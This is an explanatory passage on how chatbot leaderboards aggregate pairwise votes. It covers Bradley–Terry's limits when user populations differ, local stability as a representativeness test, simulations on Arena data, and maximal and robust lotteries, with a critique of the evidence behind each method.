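In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) argue that a single ranking may not serve everyone, because people use chatbots for different purposes. They give an example with six chatbots and two different populations.

In the first population, 60% of users rank the chatbots a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In the second, ten equally large groups each have a different order, and each user's favourite is a, b or c. In both populations, the chatbot that comes earlier in the alphabet wins 60% of the votes in every pair.

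Because the pairwise results are identical, Bradley–Terry gives the same ranking for both populations, with a first and f last. In the second population, a user who tries the top three chatbots will find a favourite, but in the first, 40% of users will find only the three they like least.

A better noise model can't fix this, because any method that uses only the total results for each pair will treat the two populations alike. Telling them apart requires several votes from the same person, since the two populations would produce the same data if each person voted only once.

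Haghtalab and colleagues use local stability, a concept from the theory of elections, to measure how well a ranking represents its users. The top $k$ chatbots are locally stable if, for every chatbot outside the group, at most $1/k$ of users prefer it to all $k$ of them. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c. This is more than one third, so the top three isn't stable. Replacing c with f makes it stable.

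They tested this on data based on Arena's 2025 release, using the 20 highest-ranked chatbots and the 20 largest categories of prompts. Their algorithms have to choose which pairs each user sees, so they couldn't use the recorded votes directly. They instead simulated users:

1. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each category.
2. Assign each simulated user to a category, in proportion to its share of votes.
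3. Draw the user's own ranking at random from around the category's ranking, with a parameter $\phi$ that controls how much users differ.

About 90% of users share their category's favourite chatbot when $\phi=0.1$, half do when $\phi=0.5$, and 11% do when $\phi=0.9$. The single Bradley–Terry ranking failed the stability test for the top four and top five at $\phi=0.1$, and for the top five at $\phi=0.5$. At $\phi=0.9$ it passed for every set size, because no large group of users agreed on an alternative. The two proposed algorithms passed in every case.

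The simulation is only modest evidence about Arena's actual voters. The failures occurred when users within a category largely agreed with one another, but Arena votes are much less predictable. The category rankings also come from fewer votes than the overall ranking, so some of the differences between them must be sampling error, which the simulation treats as real disagreement between users.

The guarantee for the new algorithms is also weak for short lists. It allows about $16/k$ of users to be dissatisfied for a single group of $k$ chatbots, which exceeds 100% for any $k$ up to 15. For a full ranking, the bound is at least four times looser, so it guarantees nothing for a list of 20. The case for these algorithms therefore depends on the simulations. They also need more votes per user as $k$ grows, while Chatbot Arena's first 240,000 votes averaged fewer than three per user.

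A simpler response is to publish separate rankings for different uses. Haghtalab and colleagues cite Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a 2025 method that makes Bradley–Terry scores depend on the prompt. Separate rankings help users who know what they want the chatbot for, but each ranking is based on fewer votes. If a category has 5% of the votes, its margins of error are about four and a half times as wide as those of the full ranking.

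### Lotteries in place of rankings

Khalaf and colleagues drop the ranking altogether. They start from the margin for each pair, which is the share of votes that $i$ won against $j$ minus the share that $j$ won:

$$M_{ij} = P_{ij} - P_{ji}.$$

A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the chatbots so that one drawn at random wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. Such a lottery always exists, even when majority preferences form a cycle. In Condorcet's cycle, each of the three chatbots gets a probability of one third.

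In the example where A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, the lottery always picks A, because A beats every rival. It would still pick A no matter how often each pair met or how many copies of B entered. This avoids the reversals that affect Bradley–Terry, but it means B's 90% win rate against C doesn't affect the choice. Someone who wants the highest average win rate, rather than a chatbot that beats every rival, would choose B.

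Lotteries can be unstable in a different way. Khalaf and colleagues describe two groups of users who disagree on one pair of chatbots. English users prefer chatbot 1 to 2, 1 to 3 and 2 to 3, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish users have the same preferences except that they prefer 3 to 1, also by 80% to 20%, so their preferences form a cycle.

Suppose the English share of the votes falls from 51% to 49%. At 51%, chatbot 1 narrowly beats 3 as well as 2, so the lottery always picks it. At 49%, chatbot 3 narrowly beats 1, and the lottery picks chatbots 1 and 3 about half the time each and chatbot 2 about 1% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry ranking is 1, 2, 3 in both cases, with almost the same scores. The single score can't represent the cycle, but it keeps a small change in the mix of voters from greatly changing the result.

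To reduce this instability, Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which maximise the worst result over a range of possible voter mixes:

$$\max_p\ \min_{M\in\mathcal{M}}\ \min_q\ p^\top M q.$$

Here $p$ is the lottery, $q$ is any opponent or mixture of opponents, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of margin tables under consideration. If one chatbot beats all its rivals in every group, the robust lottery always picks it.

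An experiment on Arena votes divided users into four groups by prompt language. The ordinary lottery, computed from the pooled votes, always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its probability among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and did substantially better in its worst language group.

Part of this advantage could come from noise. Smaller language groups have fewer votes, so some chatbots will appear unusually strong or weak there by chance. A method that focuses on the worst result will tend to react to those errors. A stronger test would choose the lottery using half the votes and measure its worst-group win rate on the other half.

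A company that can offer several chatbots could treat the four as a shortlist. But someone who has to pick one still needs to know how the candidates do on their own kind of prompt, and neither the lottery's probabilities nor a pooled Bradley–Terry score provides that.
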